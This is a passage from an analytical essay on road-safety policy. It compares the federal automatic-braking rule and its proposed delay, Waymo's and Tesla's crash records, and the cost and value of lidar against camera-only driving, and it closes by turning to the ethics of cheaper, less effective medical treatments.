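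They also say that nobody has an accepted way to tell whether a car has reached a given level of safety. This is a bigger problem for the permissive rule than for the strict ones. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Using deaths alone, a developer would need roughly 50 billion miles to distinguish a car that is 10% safer than a human driver from one that is no safer, and about 650 million miles if the car is 75% safer. Waymo, which has driven further without a human at the wheel than any other American company, has passed 200 million. Injuries and minor crashes accumulate faster, but a car can have few minor crashes and still fail in the rare situations that kill people. A regulator that adopts the 10% rule is therefore partly guessing, and some of the cars it admits could be worse than human drivers.

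Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on driverless car safety, has argued against accepting extra risk now in exchange for lives that developers promise to save later. RAND's model avoids this objection by assuming that the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day, but the objection still applies if nobody can check whether they are.

Others doubt that the cars will ever be 90% safer. RAND's article says that human error causes more than 90% of crashes, which suggests that removing the human driver could prevent most of them. But in 2020, IIHS researchers examined more than 5,000 crashes and estimated that better sensors and an alert, sober driver would prevent only about a third. Most of the rest involved misjudging what someone else would do or choices such as driving too fast. To avoid those crashes, the cars would have to put safety ahead of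 their passengers' wishes. If a third is the limit, a rule requiring cars to be 75% or 90% safer would keep them off the road permanently. That would strengthen RAND's argument against strict thresholds, but it would also mean the cars could save fewer lives.

RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded the driverless delivery company Nuro and worked on Google's driverless car project, and says that neither he nor those companies influenced the report. This may matter to readers because the report's conclusions favor early release, but the reconstruction above gives similar totals from the published assumptions.

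The model compares release dates, not prices. Its early and late cars are the same product at different stages, so it can't be used to rank a cheap system against an expensive one. If a cheap camera-only car could later become as safe as an expensive car through software alone, RAND's reasoning would apply quite well. If it needed another sensor, software updates couldn't make the early cars as safe, and the 45% figure would be the main concern.

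### The 2016 braking pledge

Emergency braking is a real example of a weak system first and a strong one later. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA to put automatic braking on at least 95% of their vehicles. They had until 2023 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and until 2026 for those up to 10,000, which include large pickups and vans. IIHS reported on December 2, 2026 that Stellantis had become the last carmaker with vehicles in the heavier class to meet the goal.

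The pledge required very little braking. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph still hits the vehicle in front, though with 64% less kinetic energy. The pledge also required a forward collision warning that met some of NHTSA's timing rules. It didn't require the system to detect pedestrians. It set no separate target for the heavier vehicles, so a company could have left many of its largest pickups without automatic braking and still met the overall 95% target.

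NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make the brakes standard three years sooner than a formal rule could, and that estimate became a reason not to write a rule. Consumer advocates had petitioned for a mandatory standard in January 2016. NHTSA denied the petition a year later, saying the pledge and its own safety ratings would achieve similar results. This is among the clearest examples on record of a satisfied regulator. Congress ordered a standard in November 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024.

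However, the brakes kept improving after the pledge, and many current systems perform far better than it required. IIHS gives its own ratings some of the credit. It added a pedestrian test in 2019, later moved part of it to night-time, and in 2024 made its test for braking behind vehicles harder. Carmakers wanted the top rating, so they had a reason to keep improving their systems even though the pledge's requirements stayed the same. They don't have to earn a high rating, though, and the weakest systems on sale still need to meet only the pledge.

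### The 2024 standard

The federal standard, FMVSS 127, is far more demanding. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. A stop from 62 mph sheds about six times as much energy as a stop from 25 mph. Most carmakers have to comply by September 2029, and small ones a year later.

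The benefits that NHTSA forecast, 362 lives and about 24,300 injuries, are totals over the life of one model year's vehicles. Yearly benefits would reach these totals once the whole fleet complies. Of the 362 lives, 238 are pedestrians and 124 are occupants of either vehicle in rear-end crashes. Nearly 90% of the injuries are in rear-end crashes.

The forecast and the cost of $354 million a year, or about $23 a vehicle, count only the improvement over the brakes that carmakers were already fitting. NHTSA assumed that 95% of new vehicles already had the necessary hardware and needed only better software, while the other 5%, mostly cars with a single camera, would have to add radar. The cost is low largely because the pledge had helped to put cameras and radar on nearly every car, so deploying A had already supplied most of the parts for B.

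The agency compared four versions of the standard. The figures below count injuries as fractions of a life. The first number in each range uses a 7% discount rate, and the second uses 3%.

| Version | Equivalent lives saved a year | Net benefit a year |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for vehicles only | 314–388 | $3.40–4.28 billion |
| Adds pedestrians in daylight | 384–473 | $4.23–5.30 billion |
| Adds pedestrians in the dark (adopted) | 517–638 | $5.82–7.26 billion |
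| Adds pedestrians when the car is turning | 555–684 | $4.18–5.73 billion |

NHTSA rejected the turning version, although it would have saved the most lives. The incremental cost, worked out from the table, shows why. Adding turns saves another 38 to 46 equivalent lives, worth roughly $450 million to $550 million at the agency's value of $11.9 million each, yet the net benefit falls by about $1.5 billion to $1.6 billion. The extra cost must therefore be about $2.1 billion a year, or some $135 a vehicle, which fits the agency's assumption that each car would need two more cameras. That is $45 million to $55 million per extra equivalent life. The average cost of the turning version is only about $4 million per life, well below the agency's $11.9 million value, so the average alone would have favored approval.

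By contrast, the darkness requirement saves another 133 to 165 equivalent lives, and the net benefit rises by almost exactly the value of those lives. This means the agency treated the extra cost as roughly zero, assuming that the same software upgrade would cover day and night. That is the weakest assumption in the analysis, because current systems struggle in the dark. But the requirement would still be worth having if it added $100 to the cost of a car, or almost $130 at the 3% discount rate.

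### The argument over the deadline

Carmakers and safety groups disagreed about timing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked for at least seven years, as did Honda, Nissan and Mitsubishi. Consumer Reports wanted most of the requirements in force within one year and the darkness tests within two. NHTSA had proposed three years for most of the rule and four for the hardest pedestrian tests, but settled on five years for everything. It called the standard "technology-forcing", meaning that most products could not yet meet it, and said that a shorter deadline would require expensive redesigns outside the normal product cycle. In Carrier Management (2024), IIHS president David Harkey welcomed the rule but called the long wait unnecessary.

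Some companies proposed a weaker standard sooner. Bosch, which makes braking systems, said cars could already meet the proposed tests up to 60 km/h (37 mph) and needed more time only for higher speeds. Volkswagen and Porsche suggested accepting the milder United Nations standard during a phase-in. NHTSA rejected the general idea of easing the requirements to make an earlier date practicable, because that would give up much of the long-run benefit. But the agency may not have had to choose. A mild standard in 2026 followed by the full one in 2029 (the "A now, then B" column of the table) would have saved more lives than the full standard alone, unless the mild one delayed the full one.

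In November 2024 NHTSA responded to carmakers' requests for changes to the rule. It clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test, deleted some unnecessary wording, and denied the other requests. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and raise prices without making anyone much safer. On January 17, 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office and froze new regulations, the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. The government asked for a pause while it reviewed the rule, and the Alliance didn't object. The case was still on hold as of April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

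On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 2031 and giving small manufacturers until September 2032. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency bases its concern about high speed and low light on early tests of 2025 models, and it is asking for evidence on unexpected braking and on whether the requirements are practicable. Morrison introduced the delay by noting that automatic braking is already "standard on almost all light-duty vehicles", a result of the pledge.

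In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Cathy Chase, president of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, replies that the industry already had more than five years. She finds the delay especially hard to understand when the same department is trying to speed up driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. That is a fair point about priorities, but it is weaker as evidence that ordinary cars could comply by 2029, because a robotaxi can carry sensors that cost far more than a $23 upgrade. AAA's night-time track tests support both sides, because cars have improved very fast since 2019 but are still far from meeting a standard that allows no contact.

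### What the delay would cost

NHTSA's announcement includes no estimate of the lives lost to the delay, but the agency's 2024 figures allow a rough one. Exempting two model years of vehicles would lead to up to 724 more deaths and about 48,600 more injuries over the following decades. Carmakers would save about $700 million. Subtracting this from the value of the lost benefits leaves a net loss of $11.6 billion to $14.5 billion.

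These are upper limits. NHTSA expected many cars to meet the standard before the deadline as companies redesigned them. If half the cars sold between 2029 and 2031 met it early, the loss would be about 360 lives. The loss would also be smaller if the agency overestimated what software can do.

Unexpected braking is the only one of NHTSA's reasons that could make the delay save lives. For that to happen, systems that carmakers rushed out in 2029 would have to kill about 360 more people per model year than systems finished in 2031. Field evidence on current automatic brakes suggests that false braking kills very few people. Stronger brakes that act at higher speeds could be more dangerous when they act by mistake, so the agency is right to ask for data, though it would need to find a very large effect.

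### Did the pledge delay the standard?

The path comparison can also be used to judge the pledge roughly. It depends on how many lives the basic brakes save per model year, and estimates of that number differ widely. The brakes cut fatal and serious rear-end crashes by about 42%. Applied to every fatal rear-end crash on American roads, that reduction would save about 1,200 lives. NHTSA's analysis of the standard covers only the 394 people a year who die in rear-end crashes between two light vehicles, which leaves out heavy trucks, motorcycles and pile-ups. Applied to those deaths, the same reduction would save about 165 lives.

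NHTSA estimated that the pledge gave a three-year head start, and each year of delay to the full standard means 362 more deaths. The pledge could therefore have delayed the standard by between about 16 months and ten years before it led to more deaths than it prevented. The case for the pledge is clearer for injuries, because halving rear-end crashes would prevent about 70,000 a year, nearly three times the additional number the standard would prevent. The pledge could have delayed the standard by more than eight years and still reduced total injuries. All of these delays should be shorter, because some carmakers would have fitted the brakes without a pledge.

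NHTSA's 2016 estimate implied that a formal rule could have taken effect around 2025. The full standard will arrive in 2029 or 2031, four to six years later, which is within the range where the pledge might have done harm. But the pledge is not to blame for the whole gap, because a rule written in 2016 would have been much more like the pledge than the full standard. It could hardly have required pedestrian detection in the dark, since the cars AAA tested three years later failed at this every time.

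NHTSA is also slow for reasons unrelated to weaker systems. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had finished six, all of them late. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. NHTSA might well have taken until 2024 even without the pledge. In that case, the pledge did not delay the rule, and its head start was longer than three years. On balance the pledge probably saved lives, though the evidence on deaths alone is too limited to be sure.

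### Splitting the deadline

NHTSA could apply the same reasoning to the proposal by keeping the 2029 date for tests that cars can already pass and moving only the hardest tests to 2031. If it postponed only the darkness tests, it would keep about three quarters of the standard's benefits in those two years. But the agency says that high speeds are also a problem, so it might have to set a lower speed for 2029, as Bosch suggested. None of the four versions it analysed in 2024 shows what that would save.

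A split deadline could also lock in the weaker system, because carmakers that have met the easier half of the rule may argue that the harder half isn't worth the trouble. Within eight model years, permanently losing the darkness tests would do more harm than the proposed delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also asks NHTSA not to weaken the requirements while it reopens the rule, and on these figures that request matters more than the date.

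The delay could be worthwhile if it protects the standard from the lawsuit. The original deadline was nearly eight years after Congress's order. If the court struck down the rule and a replacement took as long, eight model years would go without the standard, four times as many as under the proposed delay. The two-year delay would then be justified if it lowered the chance of losing the rule by at least 25 percentage points. NHTSA hasn't given this as a reason for the delay, and the Alliance hasn't promised to drop the case.

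## Worked case: cameras alone or cameras with lidar

NHTSA estimated the lives saved and the cost for every version of the braking standard it considered. Nobody has done this for the choice between cameras alone and cameras with lidar. Tesla and Waymo publish different figures about different kinds of driving, and outside researchers can check only some of them.

### What each company argues

Tesla set out its case for cameras alone at its "Autonomy Day" event in April 2019, where chief executive Elon Musk said that anyone relying on lidar was "doomed". Miller recounts that Andrej Karpathy, who then ran the company's AI work, argued that camera images already contain what a car needs, because people drive with eyes and a brain and designed road signs and traffic lights for eyes. He considered lidar a crutch that gave "a false sense of progress".

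Tesla's case for cameras also depends on scale. Cameras are cheap enough to put on every Tesla, and each car can send back recordings of situations its software handled badly. Engineers find similar examples across the fleet, retrain the software on them and send out a new version. By 2019 Tesla had more than a billion miles of data from cars with its Autopilot driver assistance, while Waymo had about 10 million. Musk also rejected detailed maps, because a car that needs a map can drive only where somebody has made one. Tesla expects the cheap system to become the better one because so many people have it.

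Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, made the opposing case in an August 2026 talk at Y Combinator's Startup School. According to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, he never named Tesla, and he accepted that humans drive with eyes alone. He called cameras a reasonable choice for a driver aid, or for a car meant to roughly match a human. But he said that in a car meant to be far better than a human, weak sensors lead to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

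His reason is that each kind of sensor fails in different conditions. In a dust storm in Phoenix, Waymo's lidar detected a pedestrian when its cameras showed almost nothing. Dolgov also said that going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes about ten times as much work as reaching 99% did. Rare conditions matter more as reliability improves. If a car fails in one hard situation out of 100, dust storms hardly affect its record, but if it fails in one out of 100,000, they could cause most of the remaining failures.

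Both companies stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the answer, and Waymo itself chose the dust storm example. But they disagree less than their slogans suggest. Dolgov concedes that cameras can reach roughly human level, while Musk thinks they can go far beyond it.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless miles and crashes for five metropolitan areas. The driverless miles there totalled 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares these crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

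| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. That variation is large because there were only three serious crashes. A 95% reduction makes a car 19 times safer, but the interval runs from about 7 to about 90 times.

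Waymo's cars avoid the most injury crashes at intersections, where they had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. The largest proportional reduction is in single-vehicle crashes, with 2 instead of 72, and the smallest is in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. In most of the Waymo rear-end crashes, someone else probably hit the Waymo.

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently reviewed companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction (interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes alone the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in police-reportable crashes varied by city, from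 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes.

One reason to trim these numbers is that about half the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there was nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of all companies' driverless cars with those of human drivers and found that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Among crashes above a set severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 44% of those in which the driverless car had a passenger. If all of Waymo's crashes had carried the higher risk, it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would be about 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82%.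 This suggests that most of the benefit is real.

Removing Waymo's allowance for unreported human crashes also lowers the injury reduction, to about 74%. Another problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these descriptions, and it recognised only 7 of the 26 in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car hit the other party. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text. But when Jang used the recorded points of contact for rear-end crashes, driverless cars still hit others only about 12 times for every 100 times others hit them, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

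The comparison covers a limited kind of driving. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". It also includes many people driving old cars. In a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, the driverless cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars alone would not close the gap.

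There is not yet enough data to tell whether driverless Waymos are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate in the IIHS study, cars driving 271 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes. A fleet with that same rate would be involved in two or fewer about 6% of the time. At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos, and in both cases someone else hit the Waymo.

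This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of lidar, because Waymo's cars also have radar, detailed maps, remote staff who advise them, professional maintenance and cautious software. Cruise's robotaxis had lidar too, and the IIHS researchers counted 41 police-reportable driverless crashes for them. Cruise announced in 2023 that its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles, which gives roughly 8 crashes per million miles, or six times Waymo's rate. The mileage is a rounded company figure and most of those miles were in San Francisco, but a difference that large suggests that software and operations matter at least as much as the sensors.

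### Tesla's supervised and driverless records

Most of Tesla's evidence comes from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which a human driver has to watch. According to the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), Tesla promotes the software as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

That figure measures the software and the driver together. If the software alone would crash once every 50,000 miles and the driver prevents 49 of every 50 crashes, together they would crash once every 2.5 million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had a police-reported crash about every 250,000 miles, so the pair would look ten times safer than a human. Without the driver, the same software would crash five times as often as a human. Software can therefore have a very good supervised record and still be too dangerous to drive alone.

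Drivers also decide when to switch the system on. About 58% of supervised miles are on highways, according to the October 2026 figures that Motorhead cites, down from 64% a year earlier. Freeways carry about a third of American driving and have fewer crashes per mile, so comparing supervised miles with average driving makes the system look safer than it is. Its crashes have increased as drivers use it more on city streets. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas using driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026. Such crashes off the highway nearly tripled in a year, and Motorhead finds that crashes rose faster than miles.

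Outsiders can't examine the worst crashes properly either. Hill and Parkinson (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*) found three more fatal crashes in federal filings, but the public versions of those filings are redacted.

Tesla's driverless record is much more relevant but much shorter. The company began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. In July its AI chief reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Federal filings list three driverless incidents a month from May to July, so the claim depends on what counts as notable. Motorhead puts the total through September at 24 incidents in nearly 2 million miles. The two-seat Cybercab, which Tesla built to be driverless, entered service in September.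 Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in its first two months but gives no mileage.

Tesla's robotaxis had 24 incidents in 2 million miles, or 12 per million. Waymo's rate in the IIHS sample was about 7 per million, even under an older reporting rule that counted more minor scrapes, so Tesla's cars probably have more small crashes. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24, while human drivers in Austin would have had about six or seven in the same distance. One crash is too few to estimate the injury rate precisely, and the true rate could be slightly better than a human's or better than Waymo's. The injury evidence doesn't support the headline that Tesla's robotaxis are less safe than humans.

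In five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them since the cars went driverless, a remote staff member was steering, usually after the car had stopped and couldn't continue. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Passengers care about the safety of the whole service, so these crashes belong in its record, but they provide little evidence about cameras.

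### Where the cars actually drive

Waymo has far more driverless coverage than Tesla, although its cars cost more. Its service reached 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 metropolitan areas by October. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. The company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to a Semafor report cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

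Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so its cars drove about 51 million miles in the following three months, or nearly 4 million a week. At that rate, they cover Tesla's entire driverless mileage through September in about half a week. Musk predicted in 2019 that more than a million Teslas with full self-driving hardware would be on the road by the middle of 2020. Tesla has built several million cars with the cameras, but its coverage is still limited by whether the software can drive alone.

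At that pace, Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year, roughly 0.006% of all US driving. Human drivers would be in four or five fatal crashes over that distance, so Waymo currently prevents about four a year if it reduces fatal crashes as much as injury crashes.

Supervised Teslas drive much further than Waymo's cars. Tesla's own counter passed 8 billion miles early in 2026, with more than 4 billion in the preceding year. At the national average death rate, 4 billion miles of driving would result in about 48 deaths. Teslas are newer than most cars and spend more time on highways, so their baseline may be half that. The supervised system would then need a net effectiveness of only 8% to 17% to prevent as many deaths as Waymo. This is the strongest argument for the cheaper system, and it may be right. But nobody outside Tesla can tell whether supervised driving prevents or adds deaths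 overall, and IIHS found no clear safety benefit from similar systems made by other companies.

### How effective a camera-only car must be

Suppose a driverless car with lidar prevents 82% of deaths, in line with Waymo's injury figures. How widely camera-only cars must be deployed to prevent as many deaths depends on where their safety levels off.

| Deaths a camera-only car prevents | Coverage it needs to save as many lives |
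|---|---|
| None (it matches a human) | No coverage is enough |
| 10% | 8.2 times that of the lidar car |
| 40% | 2.1 times |
| 75% | 1.1 times |

If Dolgov is right that cameras alone can only match a human driver, they would save no lives, however cheap or common they are. If cameras can reach 75%, almost any price advantage is enough for them to save more lives than cameras with lidar. RAND's case for releasing cars early also depends on whether the cars keep improving, which camera-only cars would have to do without new sensors.

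### When lidar costs a few hundred dollars

The 2019 contrast between more than $100,000 of equipment on a Waymo and about $2,000 on a Tesla is out of date. A spinning roof-mounted lidar cost about $75,000 in the early 2010s. In November 2024 Hesai, one of the largest lidar makers, told Reuters that its next model would sell for under $200 in 2025. Chinese buyers can now get lidar on ordinary cars. In 2025 Leapmotor sold a version of its B10 with lidar for about 120,000 yuan (roughly $17,000), and Toyota's joint venture in Guangzhou sold the bZ3X with lidar for about 150,000 yuan (roughly $21,000).

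Full sensor sets have become cheaper too. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in 2025 that the sensors on one of Waymo's Jaguars cost about $9,300, compared with $400 for those on a Tesla Model Y. In 2024 the Chinese company Baidu priced a complete robotaxi, including lidar, at about $28,000. Waymo doesn't publish the cost of its newest system, which uses 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars.

At these prices, the better system may no longer be scarce. Suppose System B in the running example cost $300 more than System A instead of $1,500 more. B would then cost 1.6 times as much as A and still be twice as effective, so even a buyer who can't afford to equip every car should choose B.

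Real lidar would be worth $300 if it raised net effectiveness by about 1 percentage point. A private car drives about 165,000 miles in 15 years, which at the national death rate means about 0.002 deaths. At $14.2 million a life, preventing all of those deaths would be worth about $28,000, and $300 is about 1% of that. Pedestrians killed at night make up about 13% of road deaths, so preventing one in thirteen of those deaths would be enough.

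Lidar may still not be on every car soon. A single forward-facing unit can improve a braking system, but a driverless car needs to cover every direction. American carmakers may not be able to buy at Chinese prices, because of tariffs and because the Pentagon has put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies, a label that Hesai disputes. The American lidar maker Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, after Volvo had dropped its product. At $1,500 a car, lidar would have to add about 5 points of net effectiveness, which is much less certain.

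Price isn't the only reason to leave out lidar. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng can buy the cheapest lidar in the world, but it began removing lidar from its new models in late 2024 because it thought its software would learn better from cameras.

### What a sensor set costs per mile

A cautious estimate for a full set of sensors and the computers to run them is $20,000. That comes to 8 cents a mile for a taxi driven 250,000 miles and 12 cents a mile for a private car driven 165,000 miles, which doesn't look very different.

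Sensors cost less per mile on a taxi than on a family car, mainly because the taxi covers its miles sooner. A taxi driving 69,000 miles a year reaches 250,000 miles in under four years, while a family takes 15 years to drive 165,000. If both borrow the money at 10% interest, the sensors cost the taxi operator about 10 cents a mile and the family about 24 cents. The operator also saves a driver's wages, which the family never had to pay.

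Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so a sensor cost of 8 cents per mile driven becomes about 16 cents per paid mile, or 80 cents on a five-mile ride. The price-comparison firm Obi put the average Waymo fare in San Francisco at about $20 in 2025, so the sensors would take about 4% of it. A cost limit that keeps lidar off family cars therefore barely affects a taxi like this one.

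Being affordable does not make the sensors worth buying, though. At the national death rate, 250,000 miles of driving result in about 0.003 deaths, and the government would value preventing them at about $43,000. If the lidar car costs $18,000 more than the camera car, it has to prevent a share of deaths about 42 percentage points higher to justify the extra cost on deaths alone. With Bloomberg's figures, the gap is $8,900 and the requirement is 21 points. Counting injuries would lower both requirements considerably. So a camera-only taxi that prevented 75% of deaths could be the better buy for society, but one that was only as safe as a human driver would be a very bad buy. An operator will calculate this differently because it pays for crashes through lawsuits and lost business.

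### When sensors disagree

There would also be no trade-off if extra sensors made a car less safe, because the cheaper system would then be the safer one. Musk claimed on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar do reduce safety. He asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" and wrote that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. He also blamed sensor disagreement for Waymo's absence from highways, but Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in three metropolitan areas that November.

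Adding a second sensor can reduce missed hazards but increase false alarms. Suppose cameras miss one hazard in 1,000 and lidar misses one in 100, for unrelated reasons. A car that brakes whenever either one detects something misses only one hazard in 100,000. But it also brakes for the false alarms of both, so if each produces the same number, the car has twice as many. For System A, which causes 4 deaths a year and fails to prevent 66, doubling the deaths it causes would be worthwhile if the extra sensor prevented more than 4 of the 66. Engineers could also make the car brake only when both sensors agree, which reduces false alarms but misses more hazards.

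Two Tesla crashes show how a car can respond wrongly when its sensors disagree. In May 2016 and March 2019, Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of trucks crossing highways in Florida. Miller treats both as failures of vision, because the cameras did not pick out a white trailer against a bright sky. But both cars also had forward radar. After the 2016 crash, Musk explained that Tesla's software ignored radar returns that looked like overhead signs, to avoid braking for nothing. The engineers had already decided which sensor the software would follow, and in this situation their choice was wrong. That supports Musk's point that combining sensors is hard, but it is weaker support for leaving out lidar, which measures an object's height far better than those radars did.

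Uber's fatal crash in 2018 is a similar case. Federal investigators found that the car's radar and lidar had detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded her earlier path each time. Uber had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking to limit false alarms.

Tesla's removal of radar, which began in 2021, is the closest thing to a test of Musk's argument. The cars kept their top IIHS rating for emergency braking. If disagreement between radar and cameras had been causing phantom braking, complaints should have fallen, but the Washington Post counted 107 complaints to NHTSA in the three months up to early 2022, compared with 34 in the 22 months before. Publicity and a growing fleet explain some of that increase, and the new software was immature, so this is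 weak evidence against his argument.

Cameras alone also have trouble in the conditions that Dolgov described. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. However, four crashes among millions of cars aren't enough to establish how often such crashes happen.

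Laboratory work shows that the way a system combines camera and lidar data affects how well it copes with lidar faults. In *BEVFusion* (2022), Liang, Xie and colleagues pointed out that many detection programs used lidar to decide where to look in the camera image. Even a slight lidar failure could leave such programs unable to detect anything, although the cameras still worked. The researchers built a program that processed the two streams separately before merging them, and it did far better under simulated lidar faults. According to Dolgov, Waymo also processes each sensor's data separately first.

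In principle, an extra sensor can't make well-designed software worse, because the software can learn to ignore it whenever that helps. But each sensor needs calibration, maintenance and engineers who could have worked on something else, which is a legitimate reason for a company to choose cameras alone. Musk's safety argument applies to badly designed combinations of cameras and lidar, and Waymo's record is strong evidence that a company can build a good one.

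### What the figures support in late 2026

Waymo's driverless cars have driven more than a hundred times as far as Tesla's and have much better evidence of safety. They can also drive enough miles to make the sensor cost per mile minor. So the argument that the cheaper system saves more lives because it is more widespread is false for driverless cars today. This could change quickly if Tesla's software becomes good enough to drive unsupervised in the millions of cars that already have cameras, though Musk has acknowledged that some older ones may need new computers.

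For cars that people own, the total depends on whether supervised driving prevents more deaths than it causes, which is unknown. No one outside the companies knows how much of Waymo's advantage comes from lidar, or how good camera-only driving will get before it stops improving.

Better reporting would answer some of this fairly easily. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report crashes but not miles, so no one can work out how often most of their cars crash. IIHS researchers want companies to report mileage by month and place, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. With that data, Tesla's driverless record could soon become informative. If its cars have half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers in Austin, about 10 million miles would be enough to show it. At last summer's pace, they would drive that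 far in a year or so.

Two kinds of study could help measure lidar's own contribution to safety. Waymo could replay its recorded drives without the lidar data and publish how often the software would have missed something that mattered. Carmakers in China already sell the same model with and without lidar, so insurers there could compare the two versions' crashes, as American researchers did for emergency braking. Buyers who pay extra for lidar may drive differently, and the more expensive version often has better software, so the comparison would need to account for both. It would still give a better estimate of what lidar is worth than another decade of comparing Tesla with Waymo.

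## Does saving more lives in total settle the choice?

Better reporting might one day show how many lives camera-only cars and lidar cars each save. People could still disagree about whether to choose the system that saves more, because a total doesn't show which people benefit or who set the cost limit. Philosophers and doctors have argued about this mostly in medicine, where a health service may have to choose between a cheap drug for many patients and a better drug for a few.

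### The argument from global health

The bioethicists Govind Persad and Ezekiel Emanuel make the fullest published case for the cheaper option in *The ethics of expanding access to cheaper, less effective treatments* (2016). Their main example is HIV. Stavudine, an older drug, controls the virus but can damage the nerves and has other serious side effects. Tenofovir is safer. In 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended tenofovir for poorer countries and advised against stavudine. Persad and Emanuel put yearly drug costs per person at about $60 for treatment with stavudine and $150 with tenofovir. At most 15 million of the 35 million people with HIV were receiving any treatment.

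The argument starts from a limited budget. Aid for global health had been roughly flat since 2010, so requiring that every patient get the best drug would leave millions with none. By the paper's figures, switching 15 million patients from stavudine to tenofovir would cost $1.35 billion a year, more than the $1.2 billion it would cost to give stavudine to all 20 million untreated people.

Persad and Emanuel then argue that three principles of justice each favor treating more people. Utility means getting the most medical benefit per dollar, and a patient's first effective treatment usually does far more good than a switch to a better one. Priority means helping the worst off first, and people with no treatment are worse off than people on a drug with side effects. Equality also favors treating more people, although defenders of a single worldwide standard usually appeal to it. Buying the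 best drug for some patients in a poor country brings them level with patients in rich countries but leaves a much larger gap between them and their untreated neighbours.

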